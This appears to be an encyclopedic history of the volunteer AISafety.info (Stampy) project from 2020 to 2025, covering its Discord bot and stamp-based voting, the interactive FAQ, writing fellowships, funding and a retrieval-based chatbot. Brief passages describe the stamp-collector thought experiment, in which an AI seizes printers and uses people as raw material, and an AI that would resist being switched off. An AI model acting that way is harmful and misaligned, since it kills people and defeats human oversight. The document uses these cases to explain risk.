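# The volunteer community behind AISafety.info (Stampy), 2022 to 2025

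## From a Discord bot to a public question-and-answer site, 2020 to 2022

AISafety.info is a public website that answers questions about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent disaster of similar scale. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project. According to the project's call for paid writers, *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, volunteers from his server on Discord, a group chat service, built the site in their free time. The site explains basic ideas such as alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and discusses common objections. In a later announcement, *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team said it aimed to create a single resource for all audiences, from people who need an introduction to people looking for research or other useful work.

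The project is also called Stampy. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, a set of slides from April 2023, lists a Discord bot, a website of edited answers, and a search and chat service as parts of one project. The bot came first, around 2020, and the website took its name.

### Rob Miles and the stamp collector

In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator*, Liron Shapira introduces Miles as the most popular AI safety teacher on YouTube, with more than a decade of videos and millions of views. Shapira is a friendly host, but his description gives a fair idea of the audience the volunteers came from. Miles runs his own channel and has also appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. The bot's name comes from one of those appearances.

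In that video Miles presented a thought experiment. A stamp collector builds an AI, connects it to the internet and gives it the single goal of collecting as many stamps as possible within a year. The machine has an accurate model of the world, which it uses to predict how many stamps each possible sequence of messages would bring in. It then sends the sequence that scores highest. It could bid for stamps at online auctions, but it would get more by taking over the world's printers and printing them. People, like stamps, are made largely of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so the highest-scoring plans use people as raw material and leave nobody alive. The machine would follow such a plan because its goal gives no weight to human lives and it is capable enough to succeed.

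Miles explained why he started the Discord server in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), a podcast interview released on 23 May. He said people enjoyed his videos but then went on with their lives because they had no obvious next step. YouTube's comment section also handled threads badly, which made it hard for viewers to talk to each other. The server was still new, and only Miles's supporters on the funding site Patreon, about a hundred people, could join. He planned to open it to others and hoped to keep the quality of conversation high as it grew. Some members had already split off to start projects together.

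One of the people who turned this group into a working project was plex, who writes under that name in lower case. When the project invited student groups to contribute, plex was the contact for server invitations and introductory calls. In a later comment, plex said he had done his AI safety work "self-funded for quite a few years" and listed AISafety.info among the results.

### How the bot and its stamps worked

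Viewers left a steady stream of questions under Miles's videos, and he had no time to write good answers to them all. He also describes himself as a perfectionist who releases videos slowly and irregularly, so new videos were not a quick way to answer them. Miles told Clearer Thinking that the bot searched the YouTube comments for questions and posted one in a Discord channel every few hours. Members with varying levels of expertise discussed the answer, and then somebody wrote a response and told the bot to post it.

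The bot held each reply for approval, because it would appear on YouTube in a semi-official capacity and Miles wanted some assurance of quality first. As part of the joke, the bot collected stamps. Other members could attach a stamp emoji to a response they thought good enough, and once a response had enough stamps, the bot posted it under the original comment.

The value of a stamp depended on the score of the member who gave it, and that score depended on the stamps other people had put on the member's own responses. Greenberg, the podcast's host, compared this to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which links from important pages count for more and a page becomes important through such links. Miles agreed that it was the same idea. Because members' scores depended on one another, the bot calculated them all at once by solving a set of linear equations, one per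 member, with NumPy, a numerical library for Python. Miles fixed his own score at one. The volunteers call the system EigenKarma, and they later used stamps to help choose paid writers.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a member's score is the sum of what everyone else passes on, and that each person passes on their own score in proportion to where their stamps went. Miles, with his fixed score of 1, has given half of his stamps to Ana's responses and a fifth to Ben's. Ana has given half of her stamps to Ben, and Ben half of his to Ana. Nobody else has stamped either of them. Then

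Ana = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × Ben

Ben = 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × Ana

and the only solution is 0.8 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. Cleo is new to the server, and her one source of credit is Ben, who has given her a tenth of his stamps, so her score is 0.06. If the bot posts a response once its stamps add up to 1.2, Ana and Ben can approve one between them. It would take twenty members of Cleo's standing to do the same.

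Without Miles's fixed score, Ana and Ben would each have half the other's score, so both would have zero. Miles told Greenberg he was unsure whether the system needed such an anchor, but he wanted one so that the standard for a good response would be his, "because it's my YouTube channel." That is a reasonable rule for replies posted on his channel, but it also means that a high score showed agreement with Miles and with people whose answers he liked, not necessarily correctness. An expert whom nobody on the server had yet stamped started with almost no influence.

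### From wiki to interactive FAQ

A reply to a YouTube comment reaches only the person who asked and whoever scrolls past, so the next viewer with the same question is likely to ask it again. The volunteers therefore built Stampy's Wiki, where anyone could add questions and write or improve the answers. On top of it they built an interactive list of frequently asked questions for the general reader. In November 2022 Miles was still sending would-be editors to the wiki. By April 2023 the answers had moved, and *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* shows them stored in Google Docs and Coda, an online service that combines documents with databases.

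The interactive design was a response to a familiar weakness of FAQs. A short FAQ is easy to read through but probably lacks the reader's question, while a long one may well include it but make it hard to find among hundreds of others. This is a bigger problem for AI risk than for most subjects, because one answer tends to raise the next question. A reader who learns that an advanced AI might resist being switched off will want to know why anyone would build it that way, and a reader with a machine learning degree will have a different question.

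Stampy's front page therefore showed only a few questions. Clicking on one opened its answer and added related questions to the list, so readers saw more on the topics that interested them while the other questions stayed hidden. According to the documentation for Stampy UI, the code behind the pages, the web address records which questions are open, collapsed or listed as related. A reader could copy the address to share the page in that state.

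A reader pointed out a drawback of this arrangement in a comment on *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. Closing a question did not remove the related questions it had added, so the page grew more cluttered as the reader opened more of them. The only ways back were to click the logo or to delete part of the web address and reload. The reader also could not tell which question had led to which. This was one person's comment, and the same person praised the content, but the long, hard-to-navigate list it describes is close to what the design was supposed to prevent.

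Visitors could type their own questions into a search box, which used semantic search to match them to stored questions by meaning rather than by shared words. Someone who types "will robots kill us all" should find an entry on whether AI could cause human extinction. In 2022 this search ran in the visitor's browser, using Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. The volunteers later built Stampy NLP, a version that runs on a server. According to its documentation, a language model converts each stored question into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the visitor's question in the same way and returns the closest entries, ten by default, each with a similarity score between 0 and 1. It also compares the stored questions with each other and gives editors a table of the most similar pairs, which is useful when many people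 submit the same question in different words.

If none of the results fitted, the visitor could click "I'm asking something else" and submit the question, which went into a table of incoming questions for the editors. This kept the old bot's best feature, which was letting the public rather than the volunteers decide what needed an answer. It also meant there would always be a backlog of unanswered questions.

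### Finding people to write answers

By late 2022 the software worked, but the content was thin. Miles wrote in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* (2022) that the project was not yet at the stage of "send this to all your friends," but was ready to take on editors who would help it get there. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can deal with a very wide range of problems, unlike a program that can only play the board game Go.) He posted it on 1 November, under the username robertskmiles, on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He planned such threads roughly once a month.

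The threads were meant to give beginners somewhere to ask questions they feared were stupid, and to supply the site with material. Beginners needed no previous knowledge and did not have to search for an answer first, and Miles asked other readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question. Anyone who posted had to accept that Stampy might reuse the text. Miles encouraged people who replied to write a little more broadly than the question required, so that the answer would also help people with similar questions, and to link to or improve any existing Stampy answer.

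The questions varied widely. On LessWrong one reader asked, *Why do people keep saying we should maximize log(odds) instead of odds?*, a technical point about how to value small gains in humanity's chance of survival. Others asked how researchers who expect disaster find any joy in life. Some wanted to know if they could help without moving to the United States or Britain or working for free. Someone asked why the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment similar to the stamp collector, couldn't just be given the added goal of not harming a single human being. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than people reliably follow any instruction in new circumstances, so an extra instruction does not help. A question and answer like that could go on the site with little editing.

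Other exchanges were harder to turn into FAQ entries. A commenter on the EA Forum asked why alignment researchers focus on human values and leave out those of animals, then added that researchers seemed to assume that once an AI can be aligned with one person, aligning it with billions of people who disagree is comparatively easy. Miles replied that a single person's wants already conflict and are barely coherent, so most of the difficulty exists even with one person, and adding more people makes the problem harder but not different in kind. The commenter was not persuaded, and guessed that aligning an AI with one person would solve less than a fifth of the problem. A forum thread can leave such a disagreement open, but an FAQ entry has to give an answer, and a reader like this commenter will think it is avoiding the question if it gives only the view most common among alignment researchers.

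The project also tried recruiting through student groups. EA NTNU, an effective altruism group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, ran a first trial with four members, all students who were very new to AI. They wrote answers on Stampy's Wiki for three hours a week over six weeks, at the group's regular work sessions. They reported that writing for a real audience was more engaging than other ways of learning about alignment, and that they put in more effort and learned more as a result. The group concluded that anyone willing to learn could do the same, and published a project description for others to copy. Watching newcomers use the wiki also gave Stampy's developers ideas for new features.

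This is thin support for such a general conclusion. Four people judged their own learning, with no test before or after and no comparison group. They had already chosen to spend their free time in an effective altruism group. The published account of the trial also advertised the project, and plex gave feedback on the draft. The account doesn't assess the quality of the answers, which matters more for a reference site than whether the writers enjoyed themselves. Beginners have the advantage of knowing what confuses other beginners, but they are also the least able to notice when a clear answer is wrong.

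### A playful name and a sober one

Viewers of Miles's videos understood why a site about human extinction had a stamp-collecting robot as its mascot. The November thread joked that Stampy was there to help everyone learn about stamp maximization, then corrected this to AGI safety. Some other people told the team that Stampy would not be serious enough for serious people, so the volunteers built a second, more professional-looking version of the same site, called Alignment.Wiki. In the same post, Miles said they would probably move again, to aisafety.info, and asked readers what they thought.

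The team moved to aisafety.info, which gradually became the main version of the site. In a later question thread, the team still presented the project as Stampy, with aisafety.info as "his professional-looking face." In the Stampy UI documentation, aisafety.info is the main site, and stampy.ai is a more playful alternative for readers who find that existential risk has become "too serious."

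## Paid fellowships, write-a-thons and the soft launch, 2023

In early 2023 the project began to pay people to write answers. It had plenty of questions from the question threads and student groups, but volunteers could work on them only in their free time. The *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. Distillation means rewriting scattered or technical material as a short, clear explanation with links to the sources. The money came from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, after Rick Schwall of that organization approached the project.

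The pay works out at a little over $14 an hour for a forty-hour week. That is low for anyone who could get a job in machine learning, and the organisers were probably hoping for people on their way into the field. They presented the writing as a good route for aspiring researchers, who would learn the material with others and write for a large audience.

### One link for every reader

The case for the fellowship began with how much someone has to know to help a newcomer to AI safety, including which introduction suits a sceptic, what each organisation does, and where the useful videos are. Few people know all of this, but if a single site had it, anyone could send newcomers the same link. The organisers expected this to save experienced people time and bring more newcomers into the field, which would eventually speed up work on AI safety.

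A commenter asked whether two earlier contests for public writing on AI safety had inspired the plan, and was told they had not. Those contests had no clear outlet for their entries, whereas Stampy had a platform three years in the making and could send Miles's viewers to it.

A better FAQ would plausibly save time, but it is less clear whether it would bring people into the field. A reader who finds a good answer may close the tab, much as Miles's viewers enjoyed his videos and went on with their lives. A single entry point also makes each mistake more harmful, because everyone who follows the link reads it.

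### Choosing writers by their public work

Applicants had to do some of the job as part of applying. They joined Miles's Discord server, signed up to the editing team, and had until 6 March to publicly write new answers or improve old ones. The application form was mainly a place to list these contributions.

The organisers looked for consistently good questions and answers, and for useful feedback to other writers, which they measured partly by stamps. They also gave credit for helping the project in other ways, such as discussing the editing guidelines, organising shared work sessions or showing other applicants how things worked.

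This let the organisers see how applicants wrote and took criticism before paying anyone, and the site also kept the work of rejected applicants. But applicants had to work unpaid with no promise of a place, and those with full-time jobs had less time to impress the organisers. The organisers said they would take into account that some people could set aside only a shorter period.

### From draft to live page

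Steven Kaas led the fellows. According to *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's application on the funding site Manifund, he also developed the systems for keeping answers accurate and readable. Volunteer editors commented on and reviewed drafts. Miles was to be the quality control manager, and plex said the site would be released to Miles's viewers once he had approved its quality.

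They worked in Google Docs. Mateusz Bagiński, a volunteer programmer who joined in September 2022 and gave the project several hours a week, says on AISafety.info's *Volunteer* page that he helped move the whole database of articles to Google Docs.

A writer picked a question from the list on Coda, or proposed a new one, and drafted a few paragraphs with links in the Google Doc for that question. The writer then tagged @feedback on Discord, a group that any contributor could volunteer to join, and revised the draft based on the comments. Once confident in the answer, the writer tagged @reviewer for a final check before it went live. Anyone could suggest changes to any document. Authors could ask for direct editing access to their own documents, and people who had earned the team's trust could edit everything.

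Any reader could comment on a published answer by clicking its edit button, which opened the Google Doc behind it. One example is Jannes Elstner's *What are the power-seeking theorems?*, which *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (markov, 2023) listed among the new answers for July. It was about mathematical results on when AI systems will tend to gain power or keep their options open.

On LessWrong, the user CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that Elstner had defined power differently from the theorems. Elstner quoted the original paper to show that the definitions matched, and the two eventually agreed that much of the dispute was about terminology. A second, stronger objection was that the theorems describe what happens across a range of possible goals, but a reader could easily take them to predict what a particular trained system will do.

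The commenter's example was a game that lasts up to a million steps. At each step the player can quit or continue, and each possible goal rewards quitting at exactly one step. At the first step, continuing is therefore the better choice under 999,999 of the million possible goals, so it would almost certainly be better under a goal picked at random. But developers do not pick goals at random. If they want a system that quits at step 436, they can reward exactly that, and the theorems give no reason to expect them to fail.

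Elstner accepted this point about the original theorems but noted that later work by the researcher Victoria Krakovna does not depend on random goals in the same way. Elstner pointed the commenter to the edit button, and the commenter promised to try to add a short caveat to the document.

So even a stranger could propose a correction to a technical answer, but this one came after the team's own review, from someone who claimed only 85 percent confidence and had read two of the three papers some months earlier. In the same thread, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the answer about the Alignment Research Center left out the main technical approach the center had pursued for about a year. Kaas made a note on the document and said the team would update it. Volunteer reviewers can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they need a specialist to point out what is missing. The team seems to have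 known this, because its Manifund application listed more contact with experts among its plans.

### What the fellows wrote

The fellows announced their work in monthly posts headed "New Distillations". The first, *Stampy’s AI Safety Info* (2023), listed 23 answers for March and invited readers to request others, however basic or advanced. The answers included *Are corporations superintelligent?*, a question that often comes up when people argue that society already copes with powerful entities that don't share its goals, and *What is mutual information?*, which is textbook mathematics. By July they also included *What is a "polytope" in a neural network?*, which few readers would probably have thought to ask.

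These lists are a poor measure of output. At least two titles from March appear again among the "new articles" for July, perhaps because someone had rewritten them. The fellows also spent much of their time improving answers that were already live, which a count of titles doesn't include.

The first fellowship also produced a set of answers for people who wanted to do something about AI risk. The team explained in *AISafety.info “How can I help?” FAQ* that AI risk had been in the news and that existing sources of advice, such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, were getting overwhelmed. The answers drew mostly on ideas from plex, Linda Linsefors and Severin Seehrich. They formed a tree in which readers started with a general page and followed links at the bottom of each answer towards advice that fitted their situation. Of everything the fellows wrote, these answers came closest to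 the original argument for a single entry point, because they led readers from learning about the problem to working on it.

### The write-a-thons and the second fellowship

For the second fellowship, Kaas replaced the open-ended trial period with a write-a-thon from 16 to 18 June, in which anyone could write and edit answers. The team organised it with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons. The best four participants would win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and a serious entry chosen at random would win $200.

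Under AISafety.info's guide for participants, each article had one main author, who had the final say on the text during the event. Others could comment or suggest changes. The organisers did not want writers to neglect each other's drafts, so they asked every author to rank, on the submission form, the people who had helped most. Someone who had not submitted an article could still apply for the fellowship if others had found them useful. The organisers mostly did not plan to publish articles during the weekend.

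The guide also allowed participants to produce a first draft with a language model, but only if they knew the subject well enough to spot falsehoods the model made up. They had to mark the draft with a comment and take responsibility for any such falsehoods. Requiring that knowledge was sensible, but it excluded many of the beginners the events were meant to attract from using this method.

The second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October, again at $2,500 a month and with at least five places. The team held another write-a-thon from 25 to 28 August, after first planning it for around the 11th. In *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28)*, Siao (2023) described helping the site as "legitimate peripheral participation", meaning useful work that newcomers can do at the edge of a community without committing much time. Participants did not need much technical knowledge,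 since some questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety.

A third event followed from 6 to 9 October. In *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (2023), Siao announced that taking part in these events was now the basis for applying to future fellowships. The $200 prize, previously awarded at random, went instead to the participant who had been most helpful to others. The change makes sense because a lottery encourages people to enter, but the site already had hundreds of drafts and needed people to finish them.

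The team does not seem to have published how many people took part in any of the three events, or how many of their drafts became live answers, so it is hard to say whether the $6,600 offered in prizes across the three was a cheap way to get articles or mainly a way to find writers.

### The soft launch

On 5 October 2023, three days after the second fellowship ended, the team asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum to review the site. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. Before a full launch on Miles's YouTube channel, the team wanted criticism from people who knew the subject.

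The team listed the feedback it wanted in rough order of importance: factual and logical errors, especially non-obvious ones; important information missing from the answers; parts that were hard to understand and ways to make the text more engaging; and oversights and ideas for new questions. It also invited specialists to advise on their own fields in a call.

The public comments on LessWrong were mostly about presentation. Readers may also have found errors in the answers and reported them through the edit buttons, which the post told them to use for corrections to particular answers.

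The site wanted to serve all audiences, but one reader, who was no expert in AI and offered to help with clarity, found that the section for people new to AI safety meant "close to nothing" to someone new to AI in general. The text opened with the claim that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, and the reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The text then moved on to superhuman skill without explaining how a machine might get it, and from there to human extinction, where the reader expected it to lose anyone without the basics.

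Kaas, who posts as steven0461, agreed that the section could use a bit more text and more links. He added that any introduction has to balance gaps in its argument against length and breadth. The same reader disliked the pop-up definitions, for which the site underlined a term like AGI every time it appeared in a paragraph. Kaas thought this was a reasonable point, but worried that a reader who skipped the first definition might not realise later that the site explained the word.

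The other main complaint was the cluttered list of expanding questions. Kaas agreed that it was confusing and said the team already planned to change how questions opened and closed, but had not settled the details. The reader had also seen "random" questions that did not seem to follow from the one they had opened. Kaas replied that this might be a bug, or that the links between the questions might not be obvious, and asked for an example. The reader also suggested colour-coding the questions and watching real users try the page, among other changes. A third commenter wanted the page to scroll after a click to show the whole answer. A team member agreed that this was a problem, though they had not noticed it before.

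The exchanges were good-natured, and the team accepted nearly all the feedback. But only volunteers were working on the interface, and the post included a call for someone to lead a redesign. The fellowships had paid for writers but not programmers, so the team could address complaints about the text much more easily than complaints about navigation.

### Visitors, money and the missing third fellowship

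In August 2023 the journalist and podcaster Michaël Trazzi asked how many people visited the site each month and how many of them ended up wanting to get involved. In the comments under markov's July list, plex wrote that the project's web addresses together had about 20,000 unique visitors a month. Kaas called the traffic "pretty low". Neither gave a figure for people who got involved.

Around the time of the soft launch, Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors over the previous 30 days, not counting anyone the launch had brought in. This count and the earlier one may not have included the same addresses, so they don't show that the audience had shrunk. Rachel Weinberg, commenting on the Manifund application, had also asked how long visitors stayed, what kind of people they were and how the site helped them. Kaas gave her the visitor count, but said little could be learned from it about the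 longer term. He also suggested that the site had some advantages over videos, such as making it easy to cover many topics and link to further reading.

By then the team had received about $100,000 for writing fellowships, with about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker. That is roughly $360 for each of the 280 live answers. This is only a rough guide, because volunteers had written some answers before the fellowships began, and the fellows also left many unfinished drafts.

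Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had offered another $75,000 for an additional fellowship but had not accepted a larger application to pay developers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later listed Lightspeed's recommendations for the round as $99,000 for "Stampy's AI Safety Info", including a first instalment of $75,000, and a separate $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info". It did not state the purpose of either grant.

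At $7,500 per person, $75,000 would have paid ten fellows for three months. According to the soft launch post, an announcement about a third fellowship was coming soon, and the October write-a-thon was supposed to help find the writers. But no announcement seems to have appeared, and there is no good evidence that a third fellowship took place. On AISafety.info's undated donation page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, the team asks for donations to continue the fellowships, so it had not dropped the idea when it wrote the page. It is unclear why no third fellowship seems to have followed, but a shortage of money for writers is not an obvious explanation, at least in late 2023.

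### How the project could fail or do harm

Asked in its Manifund application how the project might go wrong, the team said the site might never attract enough readers to justify its cost, for example if the answers never became good enough for a full launch. The team thought it had made visible, steady progress but did not rule out that outcome.

The site could also attract many readers and make things worse. Its answers mostly presented views that were common among people working on AI safety. If those views were wrong or confused, the site would spread the mistake and lead people to make bad decisions. Even if the views were correct, a reader might come away convinced that AI will be enormously powerful but not that alignment is difficult, and so have a new reason to help build it as fast as possible.

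That last worry is in tension with the team's claim, in the same application, that better public understanding of AI risk helps under a wide range of assumptions. It may well help on average, but visitor counts do not measure which half of the message people remember, and the team reported no survey or test of what readers had understood.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described a grant of $121,575 to Miles for a year of videos, community work and the FAQ. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought the rest of Miles's work was unlikely to be as valuable as his videos, though much of the evidence was private. The fund manager who investigated the grant still thought the other work was significantly better than the weakest projects the fund supported.

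The fund also gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit with about fifteen projects, including AISafety.info. Some of the fund's managers feared that the group was spreading itself too thin, and that newcomers who met AI safety through its work might "become unimpressed with the field as a result". They were judging all the projects together, not the FAQ alone, but the reader of the "New to AI Safety" section had described the same danger. Oliver Habryka, another manager, supported the grant mainly because of the past work of the group's leaders, including plex's help in moderating Miles's Discord server. The managers voted to approve the grant.

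## The Stampy chatbot and its dataset, 2023 to 2025

The fellows could not write answers to every question visitors would ask. In its Manifund application, AISafety.info therefore planned for people to answer the most common questions and for an "automated distiller" to handle the "long tail" of rare ones. The distiller was a chatbot, also called Stampy, that searched a collection of writing on alignment and summarised what it found, with links to the sources.

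Writing an answer takes about the same effort however many people read it, so it is an inefficient way to handle a question that comes up once a year. A chatbot can answer such a question with almost no extra effort, but nobody checks the answer before the visitor reads it. The literature probably also covers rare questions least well, so the chatbot's main job, answering them, was hard.

### A dataset from AI Safety Camp

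The chatbot searches the Alignment Research Dataset, which Kirchner, Smith and colleagues began at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects. They published a paper about the dataset in June 2022. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the paper as *Researching Alignment Research*, while the Stampy volunteers cite it as *Understanding AI alignment research*.

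To map the field, Kirchner and colleagues used a program to sort papers and forum posts into five groups by the similarity of their titles and summaries. They labelled the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. At first, researchers seemed to be putting fewer alignment papers on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers before peer review, but the team suspected that it had missed recent ones. It trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers they cite, ran it over arXiv's AI section and added those that scored above 75 percent. With these papers included, the data showed a rapid rise.

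A gap like that is harder to notice in a chatbot, because its answers can be fluent even when papers are missing from the collection. Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested using their data for a search service, and had a prototype.

### The $5,000 bounty

In early 2023 the LessWrong user ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best conversational agent on AI risk built by the end of March. In *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, ArthurB described a wave of people discovering the subject and raising the same weak objections. ArthurB thought that educating them would not save humanity, but might make the leading developers slightly more careful and buy some time. Newcomers would not read the long essay collections that forum regulars recommended, ArthurB argued. They might read an FAQ, but a chatbot that searched those essays and answered "with infinite patience" would be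 better.

Some commenters disagreed. One strongly preferred an FAQ or a list of good responses, and expected carefully curated information to be better than even a fairly good chatbot. Another mildly preferred that entrants work with Stampy, reasoning that newcomers would be better off with a small number of educational sources that used the same language.

In the comments, Stampy's volunteers said they hoped to combine search with a model fine-tuned (trained further) on alignment writing. ArthurB thought fine-tuning was unnecessary, arguing that if a model answered from search results, its mistakes were more likely to be irrelevant than to contradict the views common on LessWrong.

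A user called laserfiche won the prize. ArthurB called the winning entry the only submission, although the same thread contains at least four others, including an early prototype from Stampy. Afterwards laserfiche offered to help the other teams, since they were all working towards the same goal.

One of those entries, AlignmentSearch, became the basis of Stampy's chatbot. Three students at McGill University had built it on the Alignment Research Dataset. Their impression was that its answers were as good as or better than those of much stronger models, including GPT-4. But when an early tester asked why people think AI is an existential risk, its answer mentioned machines turning humans into paper clips without explaining why a machine would do that. The tester concluded that it had trouble with basic questions. The students agreed that it sometimes did, but said they saw fewer such errors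 when it searched the full dataset.

The slides for a meeting on 13 April 2023, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, list five prototypes to demonstrate and include combining them among the next steps. O'Connell, a volunteer programmer, contributed code for loading the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. In the Manifund application, the team proposed that Chris Canal, who had experience managing software projects, lead the developers. AISafety.info's launch post for the chatbot, *AI Safety Chatbot*, probably dates from the end of 2023. At launch, the team still called the chatbot a very early prototype.

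### What the chatbot searches

On Hugging Face, the volunteers' *AI Alignment Research Dataset* page gave a total of 14,271 documents in a copy from 17 October 2024. The count is probably from about August 2023, because nobody had edited the page for a year when another copy was made in August 2024. That second copy, of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, has the size of the file for each kind of source:

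| Source | Size (MB) |
|---|---|
| Papers from arXiv | 117 |
| Alignment Forum, a forum for alignment researchers | 80 |
| Individually chosen documents | 70 |
| LessWrong | 56 |
| Blogs, including those of OpenAI and DeepMind | 56 |
| EA Forum | 29 |
| YouTube playlists and channels | 21 |
| AISafety.info's own answers | 0.9 |

A few smaller files, such as the reading list of an AI safety course, bring the total to about 440 megabytes. The three forums make up more than a third of it. The site's own answers make up about 0.2 percent, though a short text that answers a question directly can still rank first in a search.

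In the launch post, AISafety.info said it had updated the dataset with more attention to quality than to quantity. AlignmentSearch had used 1.2 gigabytes of text, including all of LessWrong. The volunteers' version was less than half as large and took only selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum, though the two size figures may not measure quite the same thing.

The volunteers also wrote a script that finds forum posts without the required subject tags and marks them for removal from the chatbot's search index, according to the code's documentation, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. AlignmentSearch had already left out LessWrong posts with negative scores. Because these filters rely on subject tags and votes, neither excludes popular, on-topic posts that are wrong.

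The volunteers warned on the Hugging Face page that the LessWrong posts gave too much weight to doom and existential risk. The warning was meant for people training models on the data, but it also applies to the chatbot. If a visitor asks how likely a catastrophe is, the passages that best match the question will often come from people who joined a forum because they were worried about catastrophe. A separate citation for each claim can then make one community's opinion look like broad agreement.

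To keep the collection current, a program checked selected sources for new articles and skipped those it had already processed. Readers could suggest more sources through a form. One reader of the launch post later noticed that the public dataset had not changed for some time, and asked whether the chatbot was up to date. The chatbot searches a separate index, so it could have been current even if the public dataset was not. However, the reader had also found that the chatbot seemed to lack information about some of the sites on AISafety.com's map of the field.

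### From a question to an answer

By the time a visitor asks a question, such as why an AI would resist being switched off, a program has already collected the texts, stored them in a database and cut them into passages of a fixed size. The launch post did not give the size, but AlignmentSearch used about 220 tokens, or roughly 160 words. An OpenAI embedding model has turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers like those behind the site's older search box, and the program has stored the vectors in Pinecone, an online database for searching them.

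The same embedding model turns the question into a vector. According to the documentation from StampyAI, each vector has 1,536 numbers, and Pinecone compares a question q with a passage p by their dot product:

similarity(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₁₅₃₆p₁₅₃₆

OpenAI's vectors all have length 1, so the result is also the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

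Here is an invented illustration with three numbers per vector instead of 1,536. The question is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Why an AI with almost any goal would want to stay on | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Emergency stop buttons on factory robots | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Export controls on computer chips | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

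If the program takes the two nearest passages, the language model gets the one that answers the question and another about factory robots. If the first passage were missing from the dataset, the one about factory robots would rank first, because some passage is always nearest, even when none answers the question.

The program then puts the passages into a prompt, along with the question and instructions for structuring the answer and formatting the citations. A language model writes the answer from this prompt. At launch the model was gpt-3.5-turbo, from the family behind the free version of ChatGPT. Programmers call the whole method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model use texts that were not in its training data, and developers can add new texts without retraining the model.

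The chatbot had three modes for readers with different backgrounds. All three used the same passages and differed only in the instructions to the model, so an easier mode could simplify the language but not select more introductory passages. Readers could also point at a common jargon term to see a one-sentence definition written by volunteers.

### Invented claims and attempts to prevent them

The team warned in the launch post that the chatbot might give inaccurate or inappropriate answers despite its citations. Language models can misread a source or invent claims. The main safeguard was that each citation linked to the cited paper or post, so readers could check the answer. But a newcomer is unlikely to work through a technical paper to do that. The team was also experimenting with different prompts and removing weak sources from the dataset.

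Its other safeguard was the site's own articles. At launch, a model always wrote the first answer, and the chatbot then suggested follow-up questions with human-written answers, which appeared on a darker background. AISafety.info's later article *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes a safer order, in which Stampy shows a human-written answer if the site has one for the question, and a model writes an answer only when there is no match. This limits generated text to the rare questions it was meant for, provided the program recognises common questions in different wording.

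Visitors could report bad answers through a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, which required an email address and copies of the question, the answer and the citations. The team used the form for testing and tracking. A commenter on the launch post asked why people couldn't just tell the bot about problems. A team member replied that the team had logs of everything but no process for finding feedback in them. The team planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and use the votes to compare prompts.

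The team does not seem to have published a quantitative evaluation of the chatbot. Someone could have done a small one by taking a hundred real questions, checking whether each citation supported its sentence, and giving the same questions to an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Without such an evaluation, there is no good way to tell how much the dataset and the citations improved the answers.

### What visitors did in the summer of 2024

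The closest thing to a test is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, one person's informal review of screen recordings of chatbot sessions from early June to early August 2024. By then Stampy was running on Anthropic's Claude model.

Much of the early use came from the developers. Many other visitors scrolled around and left. Some clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to another. Only a few typed serious questions of their own. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective. A game programmer in Cape Town who was thinking of moving into AI safety asked for advice, and a visitor in Iowa had to rephrase a question several times before Stampy understood it. The reviewer found the answers to such questions satisfactory. A few people used Spanish or Chinese, apparently without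 trouble.

The chatbot had many faults. A question about whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message, and on 28 June a visitor who asked why people assume future AI will be much smarter than humans got no response for several minutes. Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. The reviewer traced nearly all the strange output to a single bug and had worked out a fix. The program was including the newest question in its summary of the earlier conversation. Another visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated answer, although the site had a human-written one. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to the stored answers by meaning, so this part of the safer design was evidently not working yet.

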